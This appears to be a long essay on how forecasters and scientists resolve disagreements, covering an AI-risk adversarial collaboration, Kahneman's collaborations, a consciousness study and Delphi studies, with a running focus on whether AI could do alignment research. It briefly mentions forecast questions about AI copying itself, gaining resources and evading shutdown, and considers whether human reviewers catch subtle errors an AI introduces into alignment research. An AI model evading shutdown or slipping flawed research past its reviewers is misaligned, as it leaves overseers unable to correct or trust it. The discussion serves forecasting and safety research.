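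| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown (ten-minute forecast) | 40% / 1% | 20% / 12% | 0.25% / 0.15% | 1.74% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 1.51% |
| Evaluators find the same abilities (one-hour forecast) | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 1.35% |
| A capable language model never describes violence, and sound theory explains why | 10% / 5% | 8% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0.49% |

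The figures in a row can come from different people, so they do not always average out as one person's credences would.

An accepted solution to alignment would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to 2%, the largest fall in the table. It ranks only fourth because participants thought it unlikely, with a median chance of 5% in both groups. The median sceptic would not change their estimate if it happened. This fits the sceptics' other arguments, since someone who thinks that AI would struggle to kill everyone, or won't be powerful enough to do so by 2100, has less reason to care whether researchers solve alignment.

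The concerned group's answers suggest that a convincing result in alignment research could change some worried people's minds, but the study provides little evidence about whether bootstrapping could produce one. None of the 37 questions asked how well AI would do alignment research or whether people could check that research. An alignment solution found by AI would count if a panel of experts, chosen by the concerned group, decided that most careful people accepted it. But a wrong solution that convinced the experts would also count, and Bowkis and colleagues fear that automated research will produce such errors. The panel's approval would be much weaker evidence to someone who shares their fear.

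Several people valued the question about violence mainly because it required a theoretical explanation. Evidence that researchers understood why a model never described violence would have impressed them more than the behaviour alone. For the same reason, some pessimists about bootstrapping might learn more from a good explanation of why an automated researcher is honest than from a long record of good behaviour.

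### Waiting for one's peers

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk from AI at 5% or more. If so, the median sceptic's own estimate would move to 1%. For the concerned group, it was whether five alignment researchers would become less worried: Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, who had all taken part in the 2021 debates, and Neel Nanda.

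The concerned group gave some weight to superforecasters. The question about them had 0.43% of the maximum VOI for the concerned group, compared with 1.15% for the sceptics. But the median sceptic would not respond at all if alignment researchers changed their minds. One sceptic, Gus, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they didn't persuade him now, their later changes of mind might not either, though that would depend on their reasons.

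Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, though it could simply be loyalty to their own group. If several careful people whose judgement you trust all become more worried by 2030, they have probably seen something that would worry you too. That is a sensible way to use other people's opinions, but it is an unhelpful crux because it gives researchers nothing to investigate. It leaves open what would persuade the peers, who may themselves be waiting for others to change their minds.

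The question about alignment researchers was also the strongest divergent crux. In the median pair, a concerned participant called Riley put the risk at 30% and a sceptic called Claire put it at 0.0000001%. Riley saw a 20% chance that the researchers would become less worried, in which case Riley's estimate would fall to 15%. Otherwise it would rise to about 34%. Claire's estimate would not change in either case. By Riley's odds, the expected gap between them stays at 30 percentage points. But Claire saw only a 1% chance that the researchers would become less worried, and VOD combines the two people's odds into a chance of about 5%, which leaves a chance of about 95% that Riley becomes more worried. The expected divergence in this case comes from combining the odds, and Riley would have no reason to predict it.

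A study of bootstrapping could run into the same difficulty if it relied on a panel of experts whom only one side trusted.

### Agreement over a longer period

The groups were closer on some long-run questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

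The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and people might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10 in the median country because of AI. (The figure for 2020–22 was about 5.7.)

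| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group therefore put the total risk at about 40%, and the sceptics put it at about 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that much of the dispute is about timing. That seems right for some participants, but the totals make the groups look more alike than they are. The concerned group's 35% for this century was mostly about extinction, while the sceptics put more weight on misery and social collapse. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The totals also rely on forecasts to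 the year 3023, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts that far ahead.

Timing also matters for bootstrapping. If AI takes four centuries to become the dominant force in the world, people have a long time to find and correct mistakes in automated alignment research, but if it takes two decades, they may have time for only a few attempts. Two people could therefore agree about how often such research contains errors and still disagree about whether bootstrapping would work.

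Participants also disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean. They forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, the only question with a deadline after 2030. Concerned participants gave this a median 43% chance and sceptics 2%, and every concerned participant gave a higher figure than any sceptic. But ten of the 22 thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that AI was becoming dangerously powerful. Others thought people could not get so much useful work out of AI unless they had learned to control it. Optimists and pessimists about bootstrapping could disagree in the same way about what a very productive automated researcher would show.

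### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues also came to suspect that some of the dispute stemmed from general beliefs about change and prediction rather than beliefs about AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that theories about the future usually turn out wrong. Concerned participants were more willing to trust an argument with several steps. They often reasoned from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and thought AI was too unusual for ordinary historical comparisons to help much.

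Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that sceptics usually assume humanity will survive unless a series of things all go wrong, while concerned participants usually assume it will not survive unless a series of things all go right. If each side lists six independent steps and gives each a 50% chance, the sceptic gets a 1.6% chance of catastrophe and the concerned participant gets a 1.6% chance of survival, because they started from different defaults.

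Estimates of bootstrapping can have the same problem. Someone who lists everything that must go right will reach a low probability of success, while someone who lists everything that must go wrong for a flawed AI to slip through will reach a high one. Either person can make their case look stronger by splitting it into more steps, especially if they ignore how the steps depend on one another.

This explanation has less direct evidence than the others, because it rests mainly on what participants wrote and whose opinions they trusted. Rosenberg and colleagues argue that people who disagreed only about facts would change their minds when they learned new ones, but they acknowledge that participants learned few new facts about the future of AI during the study. Some of these starting points do respond to evidence, since the participant who checked what had happened to other human species became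 less worried.

### How far to trust the answers

People may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would make little difference to their estimates. For example, the median estimate was 20% if the United States adopted at least four of twelve proposed AI policies, and 23% if it did not. Yet the most common reason they gave for lowering their estimates during the study was the political response to GPT-4.

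Answers also changed with the time participants spent thinking. Participants considered what they would believe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant said 37%, well above their initial estimate. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, well below it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some people thought disasters would show how dangerous AI was, while others presumably thought they would frighten governments into action.

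With only 11 people in each group, chance also affected the rankings. The organisers repeatedly drew new samples of 11 from each group's answers to see how much the rankings changed. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but most of the sceptics' middle and lower rankings were largely noise. The finding that no question would close much of the gap is more reliable than the exact rankings.

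Most of the questions will not have answers until 2030. One of them was whether AI would be responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the remaining Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic thought this more likely (20%) than the median concerned participant did (10%). Both groups' median forecasts implied that such a result would hardly change their estimates of the risk. The sceptics' estimate would be 0.12% with it and 0.10% without it, and the concerned group's would be 20% with it and 24% without it.

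## Adversarial collaborations in psychology and neuroscience

The 2023 project on AI risk borrowed its method from psychology. Scientists who disagree usually argue in journals through a series of critiques and replies. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this "angry science". In his experience, critics attack the weakest argument in a caricature of their opponent's position, and hardly anyone concedes anything. He proposed that opponents instead design a study together, say beforehand what each expects it to find, and publish the result jointly. Gary Latham and Edwin Locke had done something similar in 1988, in a dispute about goal setting, but Kahneman didn't know this when he developed his rules.

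### Why the method needs rules

Kahneman describes his first attempt in the 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. About 40 years earlier, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had discovered an effect involving apparent motion but disagreed about the role of attention in it. Each time he designed an experiment, she agreed beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result came out as he had predicted, and within minutes she found a clever reason why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when she finally designed a test of his theory and he lost, and he joked that an unwelcome result gives people an extra 15 IQ points.

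His explanation is that people reason forwards from a theory to its consequences. To reconcile a theory with a result that seems to contradict it, they need a further assumption, and few will search hard for one while the result is hypothetical, since it is easier to agree that the test is fair. Once they know the result, they can work backwards from it to the assumption they need, which is much easier.

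Suppose a scientist is 80% sure of her theory and agrees that a certain result has a 10% chance if the theory is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. If the result occurs, her confidence should fall to 33% by Bayes' rule. But if she then thinks of a new explanation and decides that the result had a 60% chance under her theory all along, her confidence falls only to 75%. She feels that she has responded honestly to the evidence and that her only mistake was accepting a bad test.

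The new explanation may be correct, so Kahneman didn't try to forbid it. He wrote his protocol with the psychologists Ralph Hertwig, an opponent, and Barbara Mellers, the arbiter they both trusted. Under the protocol, participants accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side can propose another experiment that uses what it has learned. The arbiter keeps the records, because people later argue about what they predicted. Kahneman told Big Think that opponents can also write up their results "in two voices", so that nobody has to agree on what the results mean. In many later projects, researchers also preregister their work by posting their predictions and planned analysis on a public site before they collect the data.

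An opponent also helps to choose a harder test. Kahneman thinks researchers unknowingly choose experiments likely to support their theory, while an opponent looks for results that the theory fails to rule out. Ceci and colleagues, whom Mayo quotes in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, argue that the opponent's motive should give everyone more confidence in the conclusions. In all three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that failed. One collaboration was about why old people regret the things they never did more than the things they did. Kahneman had claimed that such regret was wistful rather than intense, and the experiment showed that it was mostly wistful but could be intense.

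Kahneman still expected few people to be persuaded. To a good first approximation, he said, "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters". He used himself as an example. His book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* had relied on studies of behavioural priming, such as one in which people walked more slowly after thinking about old age. When other researchers could not reproduce many of these studies, he retracted the chapter on them, but he could not name one important opinion he had changed as a result. Keeping those opinions could be reasonable if he had enough other grounds for them. He didn't defend himself this way, because the studies had seemed important to him at the time.

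### Income and happiness

Kahneman's last well-known collaboration went better than his rule of thumb would suggest. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021 the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well past $200,000. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) set out to explain how both results could come from sound data. Mellers again acted as facilitator.

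They first agreed that both earlier studies had tried to measure the same thing and that Killingsworth's method was better. He had prompted 33,391 working adults on their phones to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale, whereas the 2010 study used yes-or-no questions about the previous day. They therefore accepted his finding that average happiness rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds about the same amount. They also agreed that the levelling-off was real and ought to appear somewhere in his data. They hypothesised that it applied only to an unhappy minority.

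To test this, they adjusted the old threshold for inflation, to about $100,000, and measured how steeply happiness rose with income below and above it for people at different levels of happiness. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. At the 30th percentile, the slope barely changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it, which neither side had expected.

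These differences cancelled out in Killingsworth's averages. In a made-up example, doubling a low income adds 3 points of happiness for unhappy people, 2 for those in the middle and 1 for happy people, while doubling a high income adds 0, 2 and 4. The average gain is 2 points in both cases, so anyone who looks only at averages will see a straight line. Killingsworth had made the common assumption that the whole distribution moves together.

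Kahneman and Deaton misdescribed their scale. High earners had scored 89% of the maximum on the questions about positive feelings, so the questions could identify unhappy people but not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth and colleagues compare this to a memory test that nearly every healthy person passes, which measures dementia rather than intelligence. If Kahneman and Deaton had written in 2010 that *unhappiness* stops falling once income reaches about $75,000, they would have been right.

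The reanalysis could have embarrassed both men. They had already accepted Killingsworth's straight line, so Kahneman would have had much more to explain if the levelling-off had appeared nowhere in Killingsworth's data. Each man ended up signing a paper that described his own error. The Washington Post soon reported that both now denied there was a $75,000 threshold, according to NCBI's *Can money buy happiness?* (2023). Deaton took no part, and the paper says that readers should not assume he agrees with it.

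This dispute was easier to settle than most because both findings were real, the decisive data already existed, and each man could keep most of what he had claimed. It also helped that the effect was small. Median happiness at $15,000 and at $250,000 differed by about five points on a 100-point scale, so neither man's view of human nature depended on the result. Killingsworth and colleagues admit they were lucky that the two studies matched so closely. Some disagreements about bootstrapping could be similar, since AI agents may do well at research with clear scores and badly at research without them, and each side may be generalising from a different kind of research.

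### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium studied a larger question: which brain activity produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, developed by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it across the brain. A burst of activity called ignition starts the broadcast. In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's proponents think the relevant network is mainly at the back of the brain.

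Planning began in 2018, and proponents of both theories helped write the predictions. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the design, and Dehaene and Tononi are among its co-authors. The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni, one of the project's leaders, told the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which helped fund the project, that the key is for opponents to agree beforehand that the test is good and that they will be willing to change their minds (*How Adversarial Collaboration Makes Better Science Better Scientists*). In his lecture, Kahneman praised the project's careful rules but predicted that the theorists would go back on this promise.

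Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* two years after the protocol, as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for particular targets. Researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The consortium set criteria for passing and failing beforehand. For the two kinds of scan, it used a third of the data to refine its analysis and kept the rest for the real test.

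The consortium gave the experiments and analysis to neutral teams. The separation was not quite complete. ARC-COGITATE's page of the same title lists Melanie Boly, a proponent of integrated information theory, as leader of one of the sites that recorded from patients.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person is seeing? | Best at the back of the brain, and adding the front does not help | At the front too | Both regions showed whether the image was a face or an object. The back clearly showed which way a face was turned, but the front showed this weakly or not at all. |
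| How does the brain sustain the experience? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | The front responds when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image. The front responded when the image appeared but not when it disappeared. |
| Which regions work in synchrony? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The front and the back, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory. A second, exploratory measure found brief links of the kind workspace theory predicts. |

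The results counted against both theories. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded the pair of responses that workspace theory predicted, although ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain did, so the equipment could detect the pattern. The evidence against integrated information theory is somewhat weaker, because its most serious failed prediction was lasting synchrony with the early visual areas, where the consortium had only 12 electrodes.

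The criteria were also lenient, because a theory could often pass if its prediction held for just one feature of the image. More importantly, the experiment tested each theory's claim about where in the brain consciousness arises, not its central mathematical or computational idea. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could respond by changing the location and keeping the idea.

Workspace theorists did not accept the verdict on their theory. A reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace …’*, counts the response to an image's appearance as a success. It adds that the study used only clearly visible images, so it could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. That is a fair description of the study, but Dehaene had helped to design it. Ferrante and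 colleagues had chosen visible images so that nobody could blame a failure on weak signals, and they had decided beforehand how central each prediction was. The reply fits Kahneman's observation that people seem to gain 15 IQ points when they explain away unwelcome results.

On the other side, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a proponent of integrated information theory, called the outcome "a victory for science" when the consortium presented it in New York in June 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). At the same event he conceded a bet with the philosopher David Chalmers, but this did not mean giving up the theory, because the bet was about whether science had identified the neural basis of consciousness at all. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons,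 McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Koch, Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache, describes a plan for more tests, this time in monkeys and mice.

Other scientists were divided. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has a theory of his own, reviewed the paper for *Nature* and doubted that it tested either theory in a meaningful way. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised the study and called integrated information theory pseudoscience. When the paper came out, Lau told The New York Times (2025) that he didn't get the impression its challenges had "done anything to the theories". Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, called the paper "a tremendous piece of work". He thought the best result to hope for was that "other people may change their minds".

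A later commentary, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, blames the measurements more, because several rival theories make the same predictions about where activity should appear. Ferrante and colleagues themselves asked for a formal way to combine evidence from different predictions and instruments. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes another consciousness project that has since adopted a Bayesian scoring scheme in advance. That should make it harder to decide afterwards which failures count, though somebody still has to choose the probabilities it uses.

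### A dispute in which AI helped

The newest of the three cases concerns a narrower claim. When people glance at a display of faces, they tend to overestimate the share that belong to a minority. Two groups of researchers had argued in the journal *PNAS* about whether people overestimate more when the minority in the display is also a minority where the viewers live. If so, something about their social surroundings affects what they see. If not, the rarity of the faces in the display may be enough to explain the error.

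In June 2026, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues described using large language models to help settle this in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The models extracted and organised the claims from each side's arguments, identified the main disagreements and drafted experiments. The human opponents refined these drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of the participants' communities to separate their effects.

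People did overestimate minorities in general, and they overestimated local minorities even more. Either group could have lost on the second finding, which favoured those who thought the community mattered. After the two groups saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged. This shows that participants can move towards each other when a dispute comes down to one measurable effect, but convergence can mean that one side moved a long way or that both moved a little.

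Mellers and colleagues present their project as an illustration. They did not compare it with one that had no AI, so it doesn't show that the AI was responsible for the outcome. They suggest that AI can make collaboration easier to start and can serve as an impartial observer, which makes the process seem fairer. People arguing about bootstrapping may find the second benefit harder to accept, because someone who thinks that AI will make subtle mistakes about alignment has a reason not to let an AI summarise the dispute.

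### How often minds change

The broadest evidence on whether participants change their minds comes from Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They found 18 projects through a literature search in 2022 and wrote to all 87 people involved. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied, including three arbiters. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their views, about 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that Isch and colleagues classed as complicated. In a typical complicated answer, one scientist said the work had shown when each side's intuition held.

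Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. Five said their opponents had not changed their minds enough. Two opponents can't both be right that the same data favour them, so some of these people were probably fooling themselves. But scientists whose theories did badly may also have been less willing to answer the survey. Nobody from a collapsed project replied, and Isch and colleagues relied on people's memories of their beliefs instead of recording those beliefs before and after each collaboration. The survey is decent evidence that scientists rarely concede completely, but it can't show how much their credences changed.

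Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026) argues that the few existing projects have failed to overcome their participants' biases and often end without a decisive conclusion. That may be too harsh, since a mixed result should change people's minds only slightly. An arbiter of several projects told Isch and colleagues that nobody had entirely changed their mind, but that the results had not warranted it because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand.

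No participant thought the research was worse than their other work, and most thought it was better, though harder. Twenty-seven of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only in the right circumstances. Open conflict was rare, partly because arbiters paused heated meetings or negotiated with each side separately.

Kahneman hoped that observers would learn even if the participants did not. He thought that when a theory is under pressure, its defenders either improve it or make excuses for it, and that everyone except perhaps the theorist can eventually see which is happening. His example was behavioural priming. Its leading researchers never conceded, but by 2022 graduate students knew not to risk their careers on it.

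This is good evidence that a field can move on without its leaders, but it does little to support adversarial collaboration. Failed replications damaged confidence in priming research, and the priming researchers had ignored Kahneman's suggestion that they replicate one another's studies. Nobody seems to have measured observers' credences before and after an adversarial collaboration. In the consciousness case, the published reactions suggest that a result can impress some experts without changing the critics' minds.

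### What repeatable experiments made possible

All these disputes concerned things that researchers could measure again. Kahneman's protocol depends on this, because it allows the loser another experiment. If a theorist explains away a result, the explanation becomes a new prediction that researchers can test on new volunteers or, as the consciousness researchers now plan to, on monkeys and mice. A theorist who turns out to be wrong loses a few years' work and suffers some embarrassment.

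Researchers can't safely run a whole bootstrap as a trial, because a failure might be irreversible or go unnoticed. They can repeat experiments on parts of it, such as testing whether reviewers notice mistakes deliberately planted in an AI's alignment research. But these experiments have the same problem as those of Ferrante and colleagues, which tested claims about brain regions instead of the theories' central ideas. Each side would have to state beforehand how much the results should count as evidence about far more capable systems, so that neither could explain them away afterward.

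Kahneman's observers also had plenty of time. Kahneman and Treisman published their experiments eight years after their talks, and the consciousness study took seven years from first plans to publication. The happiness dispute was much quicker because the opponents could reanalyse data that one of them already had. Killingsworth published his challenge in 2021, and the journal received the joint paper in May 2022.

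## Delphi studies and how panellists revise their answers

A Delphi study requires less of its participants than an adversarial collaboration, which needs opponents who will work together, often for years. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, without having to meet. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts answer the same questions again, often for three rounds or more.

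*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) explains how a Delphi study is supposed to avoid the usual problems of committees. In a committee, the person who talks most has a lot of influence, much of the talk is irrelevant, and people feel pressure to agree. In a Delphi study, panellists answer anonymously and the organisers control what feedback they see. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so the panellists don't have to agree.

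The answers nevertheless tend to move closer together. People can converge without becoming more accurate, so if optimists and pessimists about bootstrapping moved closer together, that alone would not show that they had learned something from each other.

### RAND's bomb estimates

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a think tank founded to advise the US Air Force. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. Their report stayed secret for ten years, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the experiment in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

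The panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Mukherjee's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?* (2017) gives the question more exactly: how many 20-kiloton bombs would cut American munitions output to a quarter of its current level?

| | Lowest answer | Median | Highest answer | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
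| Round 1 | 50 | 200 | 5,000 | 100 |
| Round 5 | 167 | 276 | 360 | 2.2 |

The median rose by 38%, so at least one expert who started at 200 or less must have ended at 276 or more. The panel therefore did more than move extreme answers towards the middle. But the narrower range doesn't show whether the experts had found better reasons or had become uncomfortable about giving unusual answers. Mukherjee adds that they could have talked to each other during the week between rounds, and that they could have agreed on a completely wrong figure. The correct figure is still unknown.

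### Questions with known answers

In 1968, Dalkey and his colleagues tried the Delphi method on questions whose answers they could look up. Groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, each student saw the group's median and the range containing the middle half of the answers.

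On 220 questions, the group's median moved closer to the truth 89 times, moved further away 51 times and stayed the same 80 times. When it changed, it improved 64% of the time, which is better than chance. Each of the 11 groups improved on at least as many questions as it got worse on. Dalkey's best result came from a group of 30 who gave a low, middle and high estimate for each question. Their median improved on ten questions and got worse on one.

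But the students' answers converged much more than they improved. In the first round, the group's average error rose in proportion to the spread of its answers, so a wide spread was a useful warning. After feedback, groups were further from the truth than first-round groups with the same spread had been. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much.

He explained part of the improvement by pointing out that students who kept their answers had usually been more accurate to begin with than students who changed them. Suppose the true answer is 100, two students say 90 and keep their answers, and three say 40. The group's mean is 60. If the three each move halfway towards that mean, to 50, the new mean is 66. The group has become more accurate because the students who knew less changed their answers, even though nobody has learned anything about the question.

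This did not account for all of the improvement. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth made bigger changes. Dalkey thought that answering again might bring out information the students had not used the first time. Still, distance from the median affected the size of the changes much more than distance from the truth did.

In a dispute about bootstrapping, the people least willing to change their answers may not be the best informed. Some have defended a position in public for years, or work for a company whose plans depend on it. If the most stubborn panellists were wrong and the others moved towards them, the others' answers would become less accurate.

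Later evidence favours Delphi more clearly. Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments comparing it with other ways of combining people's judgements in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999). Delphi groups did better than a simple statistical combination of separate answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties.

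If Delphi made no difference and the studies were independent, it would win at least 12 of 14 untied comparisons with simple averaging less than 1% of the time, and at least five of six with discussion about 11% of the time. The advantage over averaging is therefore fairly well supported, and the advantage over discussion less so. Counting wins doesn't show how large either advantage is. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, and they warn that laboratory versions differ from the original idea in ways that make the results hard to generalise.

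Sackman (1974) was harsher in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published. He argued that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had shown its principles and methods to be scientifically sound. The results Rowe and Wright collected answer part of this complaint, but only for questions whose answers can be checked.

Dalkey called claims with strong evidence knowledge, claims with almost none speculation, and everything in between opinion. He tested Delphi on opinion and said it was hard to know how useful "refined speculation" would be to a decision-maker. The question of whether an AI several generations from now could align its successor is much closer to speculation than the question of how many telephones there are in Africa.

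### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Suppose someone plants mistakes in an AI's alignment research, and five experts forecast what share of them human reviewers will catch. The reviewers will in fact catch 30%. After the first round, the experts see one another's numbers, along with a persuasive note from Dora about how careful reviewers are.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Error in round 1 | Error in round 2 |
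|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 40% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Ben | 35% | 45% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Carl | 50% | 55% | 20 points | 25 points |
| Dora | 65% | 65% | 35 points | 35 points |
| Ed | 80% | 70% | 50 points | 40 points |
| Median | 50% | 55% | 20 points | 25 points |

The range of answers has halved, from 20%–80% in the first round to 40%–70% in the second, but the median has moved further from the truth. Ben, who had the best answer, is now three times as far off. The range no longer includes the true figure, so anyone who treated it as a measure of the uncertainty would rule out the right answer.

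If the true figure were 65%, the same two rounds would count as a success, because the median's error would fall from 15 points to 10. Someone who saw only the forecasts could not tell whether the rounds had succeeded.

Agreement can make people overconfident even when it brings them closer to the truth. Suppose five experts have equally good, independent information. Once they see each other's estimates, each should move to the average. All five will then give the same answer, but it rests on the same five pieces of information as before. If their agreement then makes them even more confident, they are counting their evidence twice.

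The median is a particularly poor summary of a panel that has split into camps. If 11 optimists put the chance that bootstrapping will work at 80% and nine pessimists put it at 20%, the median is 80%. With two fewer optimists and two more pessimists, it would be 20%. In either case, nearly half the panel would find themselves far from the median, and which camp that was would depend only on who had joined the panel. Those panellists might ignore the median, since participants in the 2023 collaboration on AI risk mostly expected to learn from changes of mind among their own peers.

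### Numbers and reasons

A panellist can make the same change to a forecast after learning that most of the others disagree or after reading an argument they had overlooked. In the first case they have learned something about the panel, and in the second they may have learned something about the question.

In most of Dalkey's experiments the students saw only numbers, and this was enough to change their answers. The further an answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to revise it, at least up to a point. Dalkey paid the students to take part but, unlike reciprocal scoring, did not reward them for predicting one another's answers.

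*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes another experiment in which participants saw only a summary of the group's answers. The questions were multiple choice, some factual and some logical, and participants had an incentive to admit when they didn't know. Even so, they influenced one another substantially. Some of this influence may be sensible, since people who know little about a question should usually give weight to the answers of others who may know more.

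Dalkey also tested whether sharing reasons improves answers. In one experiment, students whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers wrote down why. The whole group saw a summary of these reasons before the third round, while a control group went through three rounds without any. The reasons did not make the answers more accurate or increase the improvement between rounds. In another experiment, which had no control group, a group that received reasons gave its best answers in the second round and then got worse.

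This evidence is thin because the controlled comparison covered only 20 questions, and a student's reason for a guess about telephones is often another guess, whereas alignment researchers could tell each other about experiments the others had not read. But participants in the 2022 tournament exchanged millions of words of explanation and changed their forecasts very little, so there is no strong reason to expect written arguments to settle a dispute about bootstrapping.

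To make the numbers less influential, Dalkey suggested that organisers tell each panellist only where they stood in the group, for example that 90% of the panel gave a lower answer. This would give the panellist a reason to think again without giving them a median to copy.

### Discussion without a required consensus

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a variant of Delphi in which experts talk to each other but don't have to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a version for estimating risks from AI.

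Each expert studies the risk model and the background material alone, then makes an estimate. The organisers look for the quantities on which the experts differ most, and a facilitator leads a discussion of those differences. Each expert then receives a summary of the discussion and makes a second estimate, which can be the same as the first. The organisers combine the second estimates and invite the experts to comment on the result.

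Dalkey's report includes an experiment that resembles this procedure. Twenty-three people answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's numbers and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered individually a third time. Seeing the numbers improved the median on eight questions and made it worse on four. Discussion improved it on nine and made it worse on eight, which is little better than chance.

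Another experiment, by a researcher named Campbell, suggests that demanding a consensus can make forecasts less accurate. Graduate students, some with business experience, forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that could use any method they liked were more accurate on two. Afterwards, the groups met to agree on a single answer for some of the indices. For the two groups that had used Delphi, the agreed answers were worse in seven cases out of nine. The other groups improved in six out of nine, perhaps because they had more room to improve. An IDEA panel does not have to agree on a single answer, though its members may still feel some pressure to do so when they talk.

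Discussion can reveal misunderstandings that a questionnaire would miss. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a Delphi-style workshop in which only seven experts gave estimates for every task. The organisers had to remove data from two experts after conversations showed that they had misinterpreted the question. Without those conversations, their answers would have looked like genuine disagreement. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their probability estimates with each task because the tasks were ordered by increasing difficulty.

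### Delphi studies of AI

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a much larger study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, from loss of privacy to misalignment, and experts judged the severity only of risks they said they knew about.

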